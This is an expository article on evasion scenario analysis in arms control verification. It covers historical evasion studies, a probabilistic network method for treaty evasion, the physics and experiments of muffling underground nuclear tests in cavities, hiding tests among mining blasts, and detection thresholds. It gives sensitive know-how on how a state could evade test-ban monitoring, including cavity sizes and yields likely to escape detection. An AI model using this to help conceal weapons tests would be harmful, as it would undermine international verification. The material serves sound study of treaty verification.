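# Evasion scenario analysis in arms control verification, from hidden nuclear tests to AI agreements

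## What is evasion scenario analysis?

Evasion scenario analysis tests an arms control agreement from the cheater's side. The analyst takes the part of a government that has signed the agreement and means to break it, and works out how that government could best do so without getting caught. The resulting account is called an evasion scenario. The analyst then asks what the attempt would cost, how likely the other parties would be to notice it, and whether success would change anyone's security.

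Evasion scenario analysis starts from the suspicion that countries might cheat, without predicting that any will. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, says that each country usually adopts, "as a cautious working hypothesis", the view that the others would cheat if they were confident enough of escaping detection.

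### Monitoring, verification and inspection

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, as when a satellite photographs a missile base. Verification means judging from that information whether the party is keeping the agreement, as when a government counts the missiles in the photographs and compares the total with the treaty limit. In a report for the US Congress, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Woolf (2011) calls that judgement "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because treaty wording can be unclear and the evidence almost always leaves some doubt.

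National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening systems, which it uses without the other side's help. For example, the United States could record the data that a Soviet missile radioed to the ground during a flight test. Treaties from 1972 onward protected these systems from interference but left the term vague. In SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, Allan Krass relays the usual American explanation that the Soviet Union would not recognise American intelligence posts in third countries and the United States would not accept a definition that excluded them.

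Other information comes with the inspected party's cooperation. In a declaration, a party formally lists the items, sites or activities that the agreement covers, such as its missiles and the bases that hold them. In a routine inspection, inspectors make a scheduled or expected visit to a declared site, for example to count the missiles at a listed base. In a challenge inspection, another party asks inspectors to visit, at short notice, a site where it suspects a violation, such as an unlisted factory that may be making missiles. Declarations and routine inspections cover only what a party has chosen to show, which is why many evasion scenarios involve undeclared sites.

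### The agreements

Three treaties limit nuclear testing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 bans underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not yet entered into force, bans every nuclear explosion.

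The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no standing inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons and requires owners to destroy their stocks. It has inspectors, and any party may request a challenge inspection of another.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It ended in 2019, after the United States withdrew. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 capped the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads they carried. Its successor, New START, has also expired, and as of April 2026 nothing had replaced it, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a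 guide from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

No treaty yet limits the development of AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China that would ban any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a set amount of computing unless a party had declared it in advance and opened it to monitoring.

### Where the method came from

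Inspectors faced determined evaders long before anyone planned evasion as an exercise. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, mentions a small arms workshop in the middle of a leather tannery, which smelled so foul that the inspecting officers never thought of going in. Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, led a study of whether an international inspectorate could police a sweeping disarmament treaty, with the United States as the model territory. To find weaknesses in his own proposals, he set up three "Evasion Teams" and asked each for a strategic plan to evade inspection. The teams worked independently from the same terms of reference. Their mix of occupations differed somewhat, and none included a soldier or a government official.

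Team A wrote on secret production, Team B on preparations before the inspectors arrive, and Team C on evasion by a second-rank power. The teams found secret production of complicated weapons very difficult, even with ingenious methods, as Melman had expected. Such weapons have many components, so the evader must succeed at many points at once, while inspectors need to catch him at only a few. Team B thought a cheater's best chance was to hide finished weapons while the inspection system was still starting up, and Melman agreed. It also sketched missiles in fixed positions under water, and weapons that as few as six men could operate.

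A short exercise by civilians is weak evidence of what a state could or could not do. Melman considered the plans only an approximation of what full-time military professionals had probably already devised.

The Geneva test-ban talks of 1958 and 1959 made this kind of planning a government task. American officials believed that a practical network could identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China "except for some underground tests of small size", according to the U.S. State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*. Planners focused on that exception, especially on the idea of muffling an underground blast by setting it off in a large cavity, which they called decoupling. In the U.S. State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, American and British experts urged continuing research into new techniques for "decoupling and concealment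 and for detection and inspection", so the same people were to study both how to hide tests and how to detect them. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that James Fisk, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, briefed the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and senior intelligence officials on the cavity idea, known as the "big hole", after technical talks that had ended without agreement on most of their report.

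Formal models followed, including Singer and Hinomoto's (1965) *Inspecting for Weapons Production a Modest Computer Simulation*, which simulated illegal weapons production under three inspection schemes. It described each scheme by how well it caught evasion and avoided false alarms.

### The parts of a scenario

A complete scenario includes a cheater's aim, a route to it, and every step the route requires. For each step, the analyst names the signature (the observable trace it leaves) and the means that could detect it. Finally, the analyst considers the cost and delay that evasion imposes and whether the result would matter.

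*A Network Methodology For Evaluation Of Treaty Verification Options* (Edmunds and Strait, 1989) shows how these fit together, using an invented treaty that limits small solid-fuel missiles. The missile's production process and all the numbers are also invented. Edmunds and Strait worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, so the cheater in their example is the Soviet Union.

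The cheater aims for a stock of missiles 20 percent above the treaty limit, which Edmunds and Strait assume is the smallest excess that would matter militarily. An aim has to be about this specific because hiding ten missiles is a different task from hiding a thousand. A cheater might instead want only a store of parts, ready for quick assembly if the treaty collapsed (analysts call this breakout).

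The route runs from factory to storage. At several points the cheater can choose between a declared site and a secret one, so Edmunds and Strait draw the choices as a network of possible routes. The table follows the one most likely to succeed. The probabilities come from Edmunds and Strait, while the signatures are the obvious signs that such work would leave.

| Step | Signature | Means that could pick it up | Chance of passing unnoticed |
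|---|---|---|---|
| Make extra motor cases at a declared plant | Higher output | None under this treaty | 1.0 |
| Make extra fuel at a declared plant | Higher output | None under this treaty | 1.0 |
| Assemble the rocket motors at a secret plant | Buildings and traffic; the motors inside | Satellites, then a challenge inspection | 0.8 |
| Test-fire the motor of a lawful missile | Nothing unlawful | None | 1.0 |
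| Finish the missiles at a declared plant | More missiles than the treaty allows | National technical means | 0.9 |
| Flight-test a lawful missile | Nothing unlawful | None | 1.0 |
| Store the extra missiles at a secret site | Buildings and traffic; the missiles inside | Satellites, then a challenge inspection | 0.8 |

Satellites have a 40 percent chance of spotting the secret assembly plant, and inspectors who then go there have a 50 percent chance of finding the illegal goods. Both have to succeed, so the chance of detection is 20 percent, and the cheater has a 0.8 chance of evading detection at this step. Multiplying the chances for each step gives the cheater's chance of evading detection along the whole route, which is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58. Storing the extra missiles at a declared base, where inspectors check tags on the rocket motors, would lower that overall chance to 0.36.

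Multiplying the probabilities this way quantifies Melman's point about the evader's many tasks. If ten steps each have a 90 percent chance of passing unnoticed, the chance that all ten do is only about 35 percent. But this calculation is right only if the steps succeed or fail independently, and often they won't. A single defector could expose every secret site at once, and a trick that hides one site from satellites may well hide the next. The probabilities are also expert opinion. Where the experts disagree, Edmunds and Strait advise running the analysis separately for each view, and they call their own figures purely illustrative.

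Some steps in an evasion scheme are much easier to detect than others. In Melman's study, engineers found that the precision gyroscopes in a long-range missile required special machine tools that only a limited number of factories could make, so those factories were an obvious place to inspect. The guidance system's electronics offered no such place, because a builder could buy suitable parts in a well-stocked radio shop.

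Edmunds and Strait do not estimate the cheater's effort, but Melman's figures show what such an estimate could look like. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of labour and probably at least two years. Woolf points out that a cheater may also have to build or alter facilities to hide the work, and may end up with less confidence in the weapon. Edmunds and Strait capture some of this by giving a flight-tested missile twice the value of one that has not been flight-tested.

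The last part of the scenario is military significance, the scale at which a violation would change the other parties' security. In the imaginary treaty this is assumed to be 20 percent, but real governments have argued about it. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration wanted to catch lesser violations too, arguing that letting them pass was politically damaging, and called its standard "effective verification". Woolf observes that, in practice, officials who testified for a treaty used the two standards in much the same way.

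### Improving a treaty and deciding on one

Negotiators use evasion scenarios to improve a verification regime while they can still change it, and governments and legislatures use them to decide whether to accept the regime they are offered.

The Livermore example shows the first. Suppose the negotiators put tags on the motor cases and post monitors at the exits of the declared plant that makes them. The chance of making extra cases there unnoticed falls from 1.0 to 0.6, so the cheater moves the work to a secret plant, and the best route's overall chance of going unnoticed drops from 0.576 to 0.457. Now suppose they also monitor the entrances of the declared plant that assembles rocket motors. The chance of evasion at that plant falls from 0.42 to 0.378, but the overall chance stays at 0.457 because the best route never went through that plant. Someone who assessed the plant by itself would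 have counted the new monitors as a gain.

Something similar happened in real negotiations, though less neatly. Woolf describes how Americans imagined elaborate ways the Soviet Union might build and keep missiles beyond the limits, and how the United States then sought monitoring provisions for the INF and START treaties that would expose such schemes.

Deciding whether to accept a treaty is harder, because some way of evading it always remains possible. The test in the Office of Technology Assessment's study is whether the treaty's benefits outweigh the significance of the violations that might go undetected, compared with having no treaty. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a Livermore paper from the mid-1980s, applies a stricter standard. It concludes that "a verifiable CTBT is a contradiction in terms" (CTBT being the comprehensive test ban), since no technology can rule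 out very small illicit explosions. The premise is true, but no arms control treaty could meet that standard, so the Office of Technology Assessment's test is more useful.

The weight given to the surviving scenario also depends on what people assume about the other side. When the Secretary of State reports to Congress on whether the United States could verify a proposal, US law requires the Secretary to assume that the other party could use every method of concealment that the text does not expressly prohibit. But in 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that a new arms treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it.

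This leaves plenty of room for misuse. In SIPRI's *Verification*, Krass complained of "professional fear-mongers" who "dream up bizarre evasion scenarios", and also of enthusiasts who think satellites can read number plates. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with some objections exposing real defects and others being attempts to kill an agreement, presented as engineering requirements. He proposes that the parties agree in advance on what kind of cheater to assume in the tests, disclose who pays for the tests, and have independent teams repeat them. A jointly trusted panel would handle the sensitive cases and release its conclusions and range of uncertainty, but not the methods, to avoid publishing instructions for evasion.

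## Can a nuclear explosion be muffled in an underground cavity?

A small nuclear explosion can be muffled in an underground cavity. In 1966 the United States exploded a 0.38-kiloton nuclear device in a cavity deep in Mississippi salt. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been if the device had been packed tightly in the salt. This ratio is called the decoupling factor. Nobody has measured a factor that high for a larger explosion. The Soviet Union exploded a device of 8 to 10 kilotons in a bigger cavity in 1976 and got a factor of only 12 to 15.

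Commercial blasters use the same principle. According to *Decoupling of Ground Shock from Explosions in Rock Cavities*, they leave space around some charges to reduce the shock to the ground.

### How a cavity weakens the signal

When a nuclear device explodes packed in rock, the shock vaporises the nearest rock and crushes and cracks the rock beyond it. The pressure falls as the shock spreads, until at some distance the rock only flexes and springs back. Seismologists call this distance the elastic radius. Murphy and Barker (1995), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Seismic Characteristics*, explain that the push at this boundary creates the waves that seismometers record. At low frequencies, the strength of the signal is proportional to the pressure P at the boundary times the cube of the boundary's radius r:

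signal ∝ P × r³

Because of the cube, the radius matters far more than the pressure. Halving the radius cuts the signal to an eighth.

A layer of air around the device makes the elastic radius smaller. The pressure of a strong shock falls with the cube of the distance in air but only with the square in rock. If the device sits in the middle of a large air-filled chamber, the shock is weak enough at the wall that the rock only flexes. The elastic boundary is then the cavity wall, which is much closer to the device than the edge of the crushed zone would have been. If the pressure were the same at both boundaries, a boundary about four times closer would be enough for a factor of 70. Most of the energy stays in the chamber as hot, compressed gas.

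The gas still pushes on the wall, so some signal always gets out, and beyond a certain size a larger cavity doesn't reduce it. Once the shock has bounced around the chamber and died down, the gas settles at a steady pressure:

P = (γ − 1) × W / V

Here W is the energy of the explosion, V is the volume of the cavity, and γ is a constant that describes how air expands. Doubling the cavity's radius cuts the pressure to an eighth but makes r³ eight times as large. P × r³ stays the same, so the signal now depends only on the yield.

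Soviet experiments from 1960 support this. *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities* (Murphy, Kitov and colleagues, 1996) analyses the records of chemical explosions in a uranium mine in Kirghizia. The team fired 0.1-ton charges in three spherical chambers, and the ground moved about equally each time, although the largest chamber had 20 times the volume of the smallest.

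A chamber that is too small can even strengthen the seismic signal. In Livermore's computer calculations for granite, reported in *Enhanced Coupling and Decoupling of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a 1-kiloton explosion produces the strongest seismic waves when its source is about 2 metres in radius.

### How large the cavity has to be

The usual rule comes from Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government. Under the Latter criterion, the steady pressure on the cavity wall must not exceed half the pressure from the weight of the rock above:

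P ≤ ½ρgh

In this formula, ρ is the density of the rock, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the depth. Rock is much stronger under compression than under tension. The overlying weight compresses the rock around the cavity, while the gas pushes outward and stretches it. The limit keeps the rock in compression during the explosion and shortly afterwards.

For a 1-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of 1 kilometre, the National Research Council's *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012), part of a US National Academies study of the test ban, gives a cavity radius of about 25 metres and a gas pressure of up to about 100 atmospheres. Such a cavity holds about 65,000 cubic metres, as much as 26 Olympic swimming pools. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) gave a similar requirement, about 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton.

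Salt has a density of about 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, so a kilometre of it exerts a pressure of 2,200 × 9.8 × 1,000, or about 21.6 million pascals. That is about 213 atmospheres. Half of that is about 106 atmospheres, so the gas pressure of 100 atmospheres narrowly meets the criterion.

With a decoupling factor of 70, a 1-kiloton explosion in a cavity produces a signal like that of a packed explosion of about 14 tons (1,000 ÷ 70), which the National Research Council rounds to 15. This assumes that a packed explosion's signal grows in proportion to its yield. A factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by 1.85 units, since each whole unit is a tenfold change in the size of the wave. Murphy and Barker expect a packed 1-kiloton explosion in hard rock in a geologically stable region to register about 4.45, and a fully decoupled one about 2.6.

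The required volume is proportional to the yield, so the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. By this calculation, 5 kilotons would need a cavity about 85 metres across. Yet the National Research Council also cites a generally accepted diameter of 73 metres for 5 kilotons at a depth of about 900 metres. That cavity would have only about 60 percent of the volume of the 85-metre one, and is equivalent to a radius of just 21 metres for 1 kiloton. The gas in it would reach about 160 atmospheres by the same calculation, while the limit at that depth is about 96. The smaller cavity might still work, because the 1966 American test exceeded the Latter criterion by a factor of 1.8 and was nearly fully decoupled. But a cheater would have no margin if the yield were higher than planned.

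A shallower cavity has to be larger to muffle the same explosion, because there is less weight on it. Murphy and Barker calculate that a 1-kiloton explosion at a depth of 161 metres would need a cavity with a radius of about 40 metres to match the 1966 result, which is four times the volume of the 25-metre cavity. But salt flows slowly under pressure, so an air-filled cavity much deeper than a kilometre tends to close up.

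### The first predictions

In March 1959 a panel of scientists advising the White House estimated that a cavity in hard rock could weaken the signal by a factor of about 700. The comparison was with Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test packed in tuff, a soft volcanic rock in Nevada. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, written by the panel's chairman, reported its calculation that if the planned monitoring network could detect 5 kilotons, a factor of 700 would hide 3.5 megatons. At the panel's figure of 150,000 cubic metres per kiloton, the hole would have been about a kilometre across. The panel acknowledged that the size and cost of the hole would make such a test very difficult.

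The panel also acknowledged that it didn't know how often cracks occur in the rock or whether they would open under the gas pressure. Its theory predicted a ground shock about 30 times weaker than open-air explosions had produced, and the panel couldn't explain the difference. It therefore asked for experiments, first with chemical explosives and later with nuclear ones.

Latter's group at RAND predicted that a cavity in salt would weaken the signal by a factor of 300, again compared with a packed explosion in tuff. A packed explosion produces a signal two or three times stronger in tuff than in salt, so part of the predicted reduction came from the difference in rock, not the cavity.

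### Experiments in salt

The first American test of the idea was Cowboy, a series of chemical explosions in 1959. According to *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities*, the experimenters worked in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana, and took measurements as far as 100 kilometres away. They fired eight charges in two spherical chambers, 3.7 and 9.1 metres across, and nine packed charges for comparison. The charges weighed between 9 and 900 kilograms.

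Latter reported a factor of about 120, comparing salt with salt, and considered this consistent with his 300. Livermore's analysis in *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* gave 100, and Murphy and colleagues later estimated about 70. All three estimates show that the cavity greatly reduced the seismic waves, but they differ by almost a factor of two for the same explosions.

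Cowboy also showed that a cavity can muffle a charge that is too large for it. In the smaller chamber, a 450-kilogram charge, about 15 times the elastic limit, was still muffled by a factor of about 30. Latter had thought the muffling might fail altogether once the rock no longer stayed elastic. Doubling the charge halved the factor again. Latter concluded that a cheater could fire 20 kilotons in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 and still escape detection by the planned network. He thought cavities would muffle nuclear explosions at least as well as chemical ones, because nuclear explosions have shorter pressure pulses. In *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960) also expected overloaded salt cavities a kilometre down to muffle explosions.

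In 1964 the United States fired Salmon, a packed 5.3-kiloton nuclear explosion, in a Mississippi salt dome. It left a cavity about 17 metres in radius, where the United States set off the 0.38-kiloton Sterling explosion in 1966. According to computer calculations made just before Sterling, the cavity would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 125. The measured factor was 72, with an uncertainty of 8.

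Researchers still disagree about whether a larger cavity would have muffled the explosion more. Murphy and Barker cite simulations that match Sterling and give decoupling factors of 100 to 200 for significantly larger cavities, but they use 70 themselves because they defer to the measurements. Denny and Goodman (1990), in *A case study of the seismic source function*, reexamined the records, confirmed the factor of 72 and found that full decoupling would raise it only slightly. Simulations have overestimated the factor before, so Denny and Goodman's figure is safer to use.

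The only large test of muffling took place at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. In 1971 the Soviet Union exploded a 64-kiloton device packed in salt, which left a cavity about 74 metres across at a depth of roughly a kilometre. In 1976 it exploded a device of 8 to 10 kilotons in that cavity. The seismic magnitudes were 6.06 and 4.06, so the second signal was 100 times weaker. But the second device's yield was 6.4 to 8 times smaller. Dividing 100 by those numbers shows that the cavity itself weakened the signal by a factor of about 12 to 16, close to the 12 to 15 that the National Research Council reports.

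The Azgir cavity had a volume of about 212,000 cubic metres, enough for some 3 kilotons at 65,000 cubic metres per kiloton, so the device was about three times too powerful for it. Cowboy's chemical charge had been 15 times too powerful for its cavity, yet the explosion was still muffled by a factor of 30. Azgir is therefore strong evidence against Latter's claim that nuclear explosions would be muffled at least as well as chemical ones in overloaded cavities. It also undermines his 20-kiloton scenario, which needed a device 10 to 20 times too powerful for its cavity.

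*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026), which examines an American claim of a secret nuclear test at China's Lop Nor site in 2020, says the Azgir cavity hid the 1976 explosion from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union. But the National Research Council lists recordings of the explosion across Europe and Asia and as far away as Canada, and says news reports promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test. The National Research Council's account is more credible because Kitov presents no station data to support his.

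### Why the predictions were too high

After Sterling, modellers adjusted their calculations to reproduce its muffling factor of 72. For Azgir, a larger explosion in a tighter cavity, the adjusted calculations gave a factor of 50 to 65, about four times too high.

The National Research Council attributes the discrepancy to the salt strength used in the models. Modellers took it from small laboratory samples or from salt that had never been through a nuclear shock, whereas the salt around the Azgir cavity had already been through a 64-kiloton explosion. Salt around a cavity that miners have dissolved with water may differ again, and little is known about its strength near the cavity wall.

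Simple models also assume that the gas presses steadily on the cavity wall from the start, but the shock first hits the wall with a brief spike well above the steady pressure. According to Murphy and Barker, in most cavities of practical interest that spike pushes the rock past its elastic limit even when the steady pressure would not. Glenn and Goldstein, two of the modellers whose calculations the National Research Council plots against the data, subtitled a 1993 paper "Simulation is easy. Prediction is difficult!", so they evidently knew of the problem.

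By the volume rule above, fully decoupling a 70-kiloton test would need a spherical cavity more than 200 metres across, and the National Research Council rejects full decoupling at that yield as impossible. The claim sometimes drawn from the Sterling result, that a factor of 70 lets a 70-kiloton test pass for a 1-kiloton one, is therefore misleading.

### Why the factor falls at high frequencies

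A cavity muffles slow vibrations much better than fast ones. Every explosion produces a range of frequencies, and the signal drops off steeply above what is called the corner frequency. The corner frequency is lower when the elastic radius is larger. For a 10-kiloton explosion, Murphy and Barker's calculations put it at about 2 hertz (vibrations per second) if the explosion is packed and 12.5 hertz if it is fully decoupled.

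Between 2 and 12.5 hertz, the packed explosion's signal weakens as frequency rises while the muffled signal stays roughly constant, so the gap between them narrows. The decoupling factor is about 70 at low frequencies but only about 15 at 10 hertz. For a 1-kiloton explosion, the drop occurs at higher frequencies, with a factor of about 30 at 15 hertz and 10 at 25 hertz.

How much this helps the monitors depends on where their instruments are. Berkner's panel assumed stations more than 2,000 kilometres from the explosion, which could easily receive only frequencies below 1 hertz, where the cavity has its full effect. The panel calculated that for nearby stations recording at about 10 hertz, its theoretical factor for 1 kiloton would drop from 700 to 350. Modern stations closer to the source often record frequencies up to 20 hertz where the rock carries high-frequency vibrations well, as it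 does in most of Russia and all of North Korea.

The Sterling data agree almost perfectly with the theory once noise in the records is properly accounted for, according to *Sterling revisited*. The original analysts had not done this, and they found a corner frequency near 10 hertz, about a quarter of the predicted value, which seemed to contradict the theory. The correction favours the monitors because a higher corner frequency means that more of the fast vibrations get out. Murphy and Barker found further support at a station 16 kilometres away that had recorded both Salmon and Sterling. They used the simple frequency model to predict Salmon's record from Sterling's, and the prediction closely matched the actual record.

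### Does it work in hard rock?

The high, well-measured decoupling factors all come from explosions in salt, which many countries lack at their test sites. Russia's Novaya Zemlya site, China's Lop Nor and the Indian and Pakistani sites have no thick salt, and North Korea has no known salt deposits at all. A cheater there would have to excavate a cavity in hard rock, which costs more, and radioactive gas would be more likely to leak through cracks in the rock.

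Nuclear tests offer little guidance on muffling. Mill Yard, a small American test in 1985, took place in soft rock in Nevada, in a hemispherical chamber 11 metres in radius. Analysts have not settled how much the chamber muffled the explosion. Fully decoupling a 1-kiloton explosion in the same rock would take a sphere about 40 metres in radius, with 96 times the volume of the Mill Yard chamber.

For hard rock, the evidence comes from chemical explosions. The Soviet experiments in Kirghizia took place in limestone, 290 metres underground, with 12 charges in cavities and 10 packed charges of up to 6 tons. Murphy and colleagues calculated a decoupling factor of about 25 for a 1-ton charge at the centre of a spherical chamber. They had published a figure of 50 before they found a calibration error. The corrected figure is still uncertain, because only one usable recording of that cavity explosion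 survives. When the Soviet team placed a 1-ton charge a metre from the wall of a larger chamber, the factor dropped to about 10.

American experimenters later fired charges of up to 4 tons in a limestone mine near Magdalena, New Mexico. The decoupling factors ranged from about 10 to 70, but the chambers were open to the mine tunnels, so some of the pressure escaped.

The Kirghizia series also tested the effect of cavity shape, which matters because a tunnel is much easier to dig than a large sphere. Two elongated chambers muffled 0.1-ton charges about as well as a sphere of the same volume. Murphy and colleagues concluded that shape makes little difference at low frequencies. Kitov, who worked on that study, now puts the muffling factor for tunnel-shaped cavities at only 5 to 10.

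Researchers disagree about how large a hard-rock cavity must be. In the Livermore calculations for granite, a radius of 20 metres counts as nearly full decoupling for a 1-kiloton explosion, and Kitov uses about the same figure. Later work cited by the National Research Council found that hard rock needs nearly the same radius as salt. Increasing the radius from 20 to 25 metres nearly doubles the amount of rock to remove.

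Results from a few tons of chemical explosive also may not apply to a one-kiloton nuclear device. Some simulations in salt suggest that chemical explosions decouple less well than nuclear ones in the same cavity, so the factor of 25 would be too low for a nuclear test. But a large cavity also crosses faults and joints that a small chamber may miss, and standard computer models treat the rock as continuous. Those models could not reproduce the results of both Sterling and Azgir even in salt, which is far more uniform.

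Because of this uncertainty, the National Research Council gives monitors and cheaters different numbers. The measured factors for chemical explosions in hard rock mostly fall between 20 and 40, so monitors who want to be 90 percent confident should assume 40. A cheater who is determined not to be caught should count on no more than 10 to 20, and should not try more than half a kiloton. At that yield, the signal would match a packed explosion of about 12 tons if the factor were 40 or 50 tons if it were 10, and the cheater would not know which until after the test.

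## What else must a secret tester get right, and how did the scenario shape the test-ban debate?

Besides weakening the seismic signal, a secret nuclear tester has to dig the cavity unnoticed, stop it collapsing, trap the radioactive gases and keep everyone involved quiet. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) considers only two evasion methods worth serious technical study: muffling a test in a cavity and hiding it among mining blasts. Its seismology subcommittee drew up nine groups of questions that an evader would have to answer.

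### The conditions for a secret test

The tester first needs suitable rock that is nearly uniform over hundreds of metres. Using a cavity left in salt by an earlier nuclear explosion would avoid the need to dig, but according to the National Research Council, monitors know every site where an explosion of 2 kilotons or more could have left one. The eight Soviet cavities large enough to fully decouple a one-kiloton explosion are in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, so Russia lost them when the Soviet Union broke up. The cavities in Russia could fully decouple only explosions smaller than a kiloton.

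The cheapest way to make a new cavity in salt is to dissolve it. Dissolving each cubic metre of salt takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water, so the 65,000-cubic-metre cavity needed for a 1-kiloton test would take about 455,000 cubic metres, or some 180 Olympic pools. Water is scarce in parts of Iran and north-western China that have salt, and the tester also has to dispose of the brine. Digging a cavity in hard rock produces rubble instead, which is probably harder to hide.

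The cavity then has to stay open. In the 1980s the Soviet Union set off 15 nuclear explosions in salt layers near Astrakhan to make storage space for gas condensate. Most, perhaps all, of the cavities closed within several years. Digging a cavity or setting off a nuclear device in it may also shift the ground above, which radar satellites can measure.

A secret tester must also contain radioactive gases, especially xenon, which is hard to trap because it reacts with almost nothing. A fully decoupled explosion does not melt the surrounding rock as a packed one does, so the gas is more likely to reach open cracks. The International Monitoring System, the test-ban treaty's worldwide network of seismic, sound and radioactivity stations, is due to have xenon detectors at 40 sites.

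The weapon must also behave as planned. If the yield is too high, the explosion overloads the cavity and the muffling weakens, as it did at Azgir. Miners, weapon designers and everyone who needs the results must keep the secret, and the site must not look like a test site if inspectors come.

A weapons programme may have to do all this more than once, since nuclear powers have usually tested a design several times before trusting it. An evader with a 90 percent chance of escaping detection in one test has an 81 percent chance over two and a 73 percent chance over three. But the National Research Council accepts that one test could be worth the risk, for example to confirm that a repaired warhead works.

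A secret tester must meet all these conditions at once because, as in Melman's study, one failure can expose the whole scheme. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Elongated chambers, for example, are easier to dig but have more wall for cracks to cross. Designers can learn more about the weapon from extra instruments, but these also give satellites more to detect. Sometimes one choice helps meet two conditions. Leith (2001), in *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, notes that in most hard rock, going deeper makes the cavity more stable and helps contain the gas.

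The subcommittee assigned no probabilities to its questions, so its list shows where a plan could fail but not how likely failure is.

### Hiding a test among mining blasts

In the United States alone, mining companies set off about 30 blasts of more than 50 tons of explosive every day, and a few blasts exceed 10 kilotons. An evader might hope that monitors would mistake a nuclear test for a mining blast.

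But miners rarely fire a large charge all at once. They use ripple firing, dividing it into small charges, typically under 100 kilograms each, and firing them in sequence, which breaks the rock better and shakes the mine less. The largest sequences last tens of seconds. In a survey of the former Soviet Union cited by the National Research Council, ripple-fired blasts typically produced signals 30 to 100 times weaker than a single explosion of the same size. A nuclear device releases its energy in an instant, so its signal stands out from the mining blast's longer, weaker signal unless the device is very small.

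The subcommittee relied on a 1993 study in which Smith used recordings of mine blasts and single explosions to see how large a hidden shot could be. He concluded that the shot should not exceed a tenth of the total explosive. The largest routine mine blasts register about magnitude 3.9, equivalent to a packed nuclear explosion of roughly 200 to 600 tons, depending on the region. A tenth of that is 20 to 60 tons.

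The subcommittee's summary puts the limit at "a few hundred tons", perhaps because it applies Smith's figure of one-tenth to the weight of the explosive. The smaller figure is more credible, because ripple firing produces a much weaker signal than detonating the same weight of explosive all at once.

Mines have other drawbacks as cover. The biggest blasts are in open pits, but a nuclear test has to be deep to contain its gases, so the evader would need both open-pit and deep mining at one site. Surface blasts also produce low-frequency sound that a deep explosion does not. And regular blasting at a mine gives monitors a record of normal signals to compare with an unusual one.

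Leith sees more promise for the evader in rockbursts, the violent failures of rock in deep mines. Some exceed magnitude 5, and he cites evidence that mining practice can often control their size and timing. The subcommittee disagrees, saying that nobody can predict rockbursts well enough to use them as cover. It adds that collapses and explosions produce seismic waves with opposite first motions, because rock moves inward in a collapse and outward in an explosion.

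### How small a test can monitors detect?

Monitors usually state a detection limit as the yield they would detect 90 percent of the time at enough stations to locate the explosion. An evader who tested at that limit would have a 10 percent chance of escaping. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the evader would have to cut the yield to about a third of the limit.

The National Research Council converts seismic magnitude into yield with this formula, for small packed explosions in regions where seismic waves travel well:

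magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

At magnitude 3.4, the yield is about 0.09 kilotons. Multiplying by a decoupling factor of 70 gives 6.2 kilotons for a cavity in salt. The table gives the results for the stations operating around 2010, with yields in kilotons.

| Stations and region | Chance of detection | Packed in rock | Cavity in salt (factor 70) | Cavity in hard rock (factor 20 to 40) |
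|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stations within 1,600 km | 10% | 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Stations within 1,600 km | 90% | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Distant stations; Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 10% | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Distant stations; Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 90% | 0.09 | 6.2 | 1.7–3.6 |
| Distant stations; other regions | 10% | 0.09 | 6.2 | 1.8–3.6 |
| Distant stations; other regions | 90% | 0.2 | 16 | 4–9 |

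The figures in the salt column seem too favorable to the evader, and the National Research Council warns against taking them literally. Nobody has achieved a factor of 70 at a kiloton or more, few places have suitable salt domes, and intelligence agencies would probably notice the mining. But where seismic waves travel poorly, as in Iran, the same magnitude corresponds to a yield about 2.5 times higher.

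Monitors watch some places much more closely. At Russia's Novaya Zemlya test site, they can detect packed explosions of 5 to 15 tons. An evader there who wanted a 90 percent chance of avoiding detection could test at most 200 tons, even in a hard-rock cavity.

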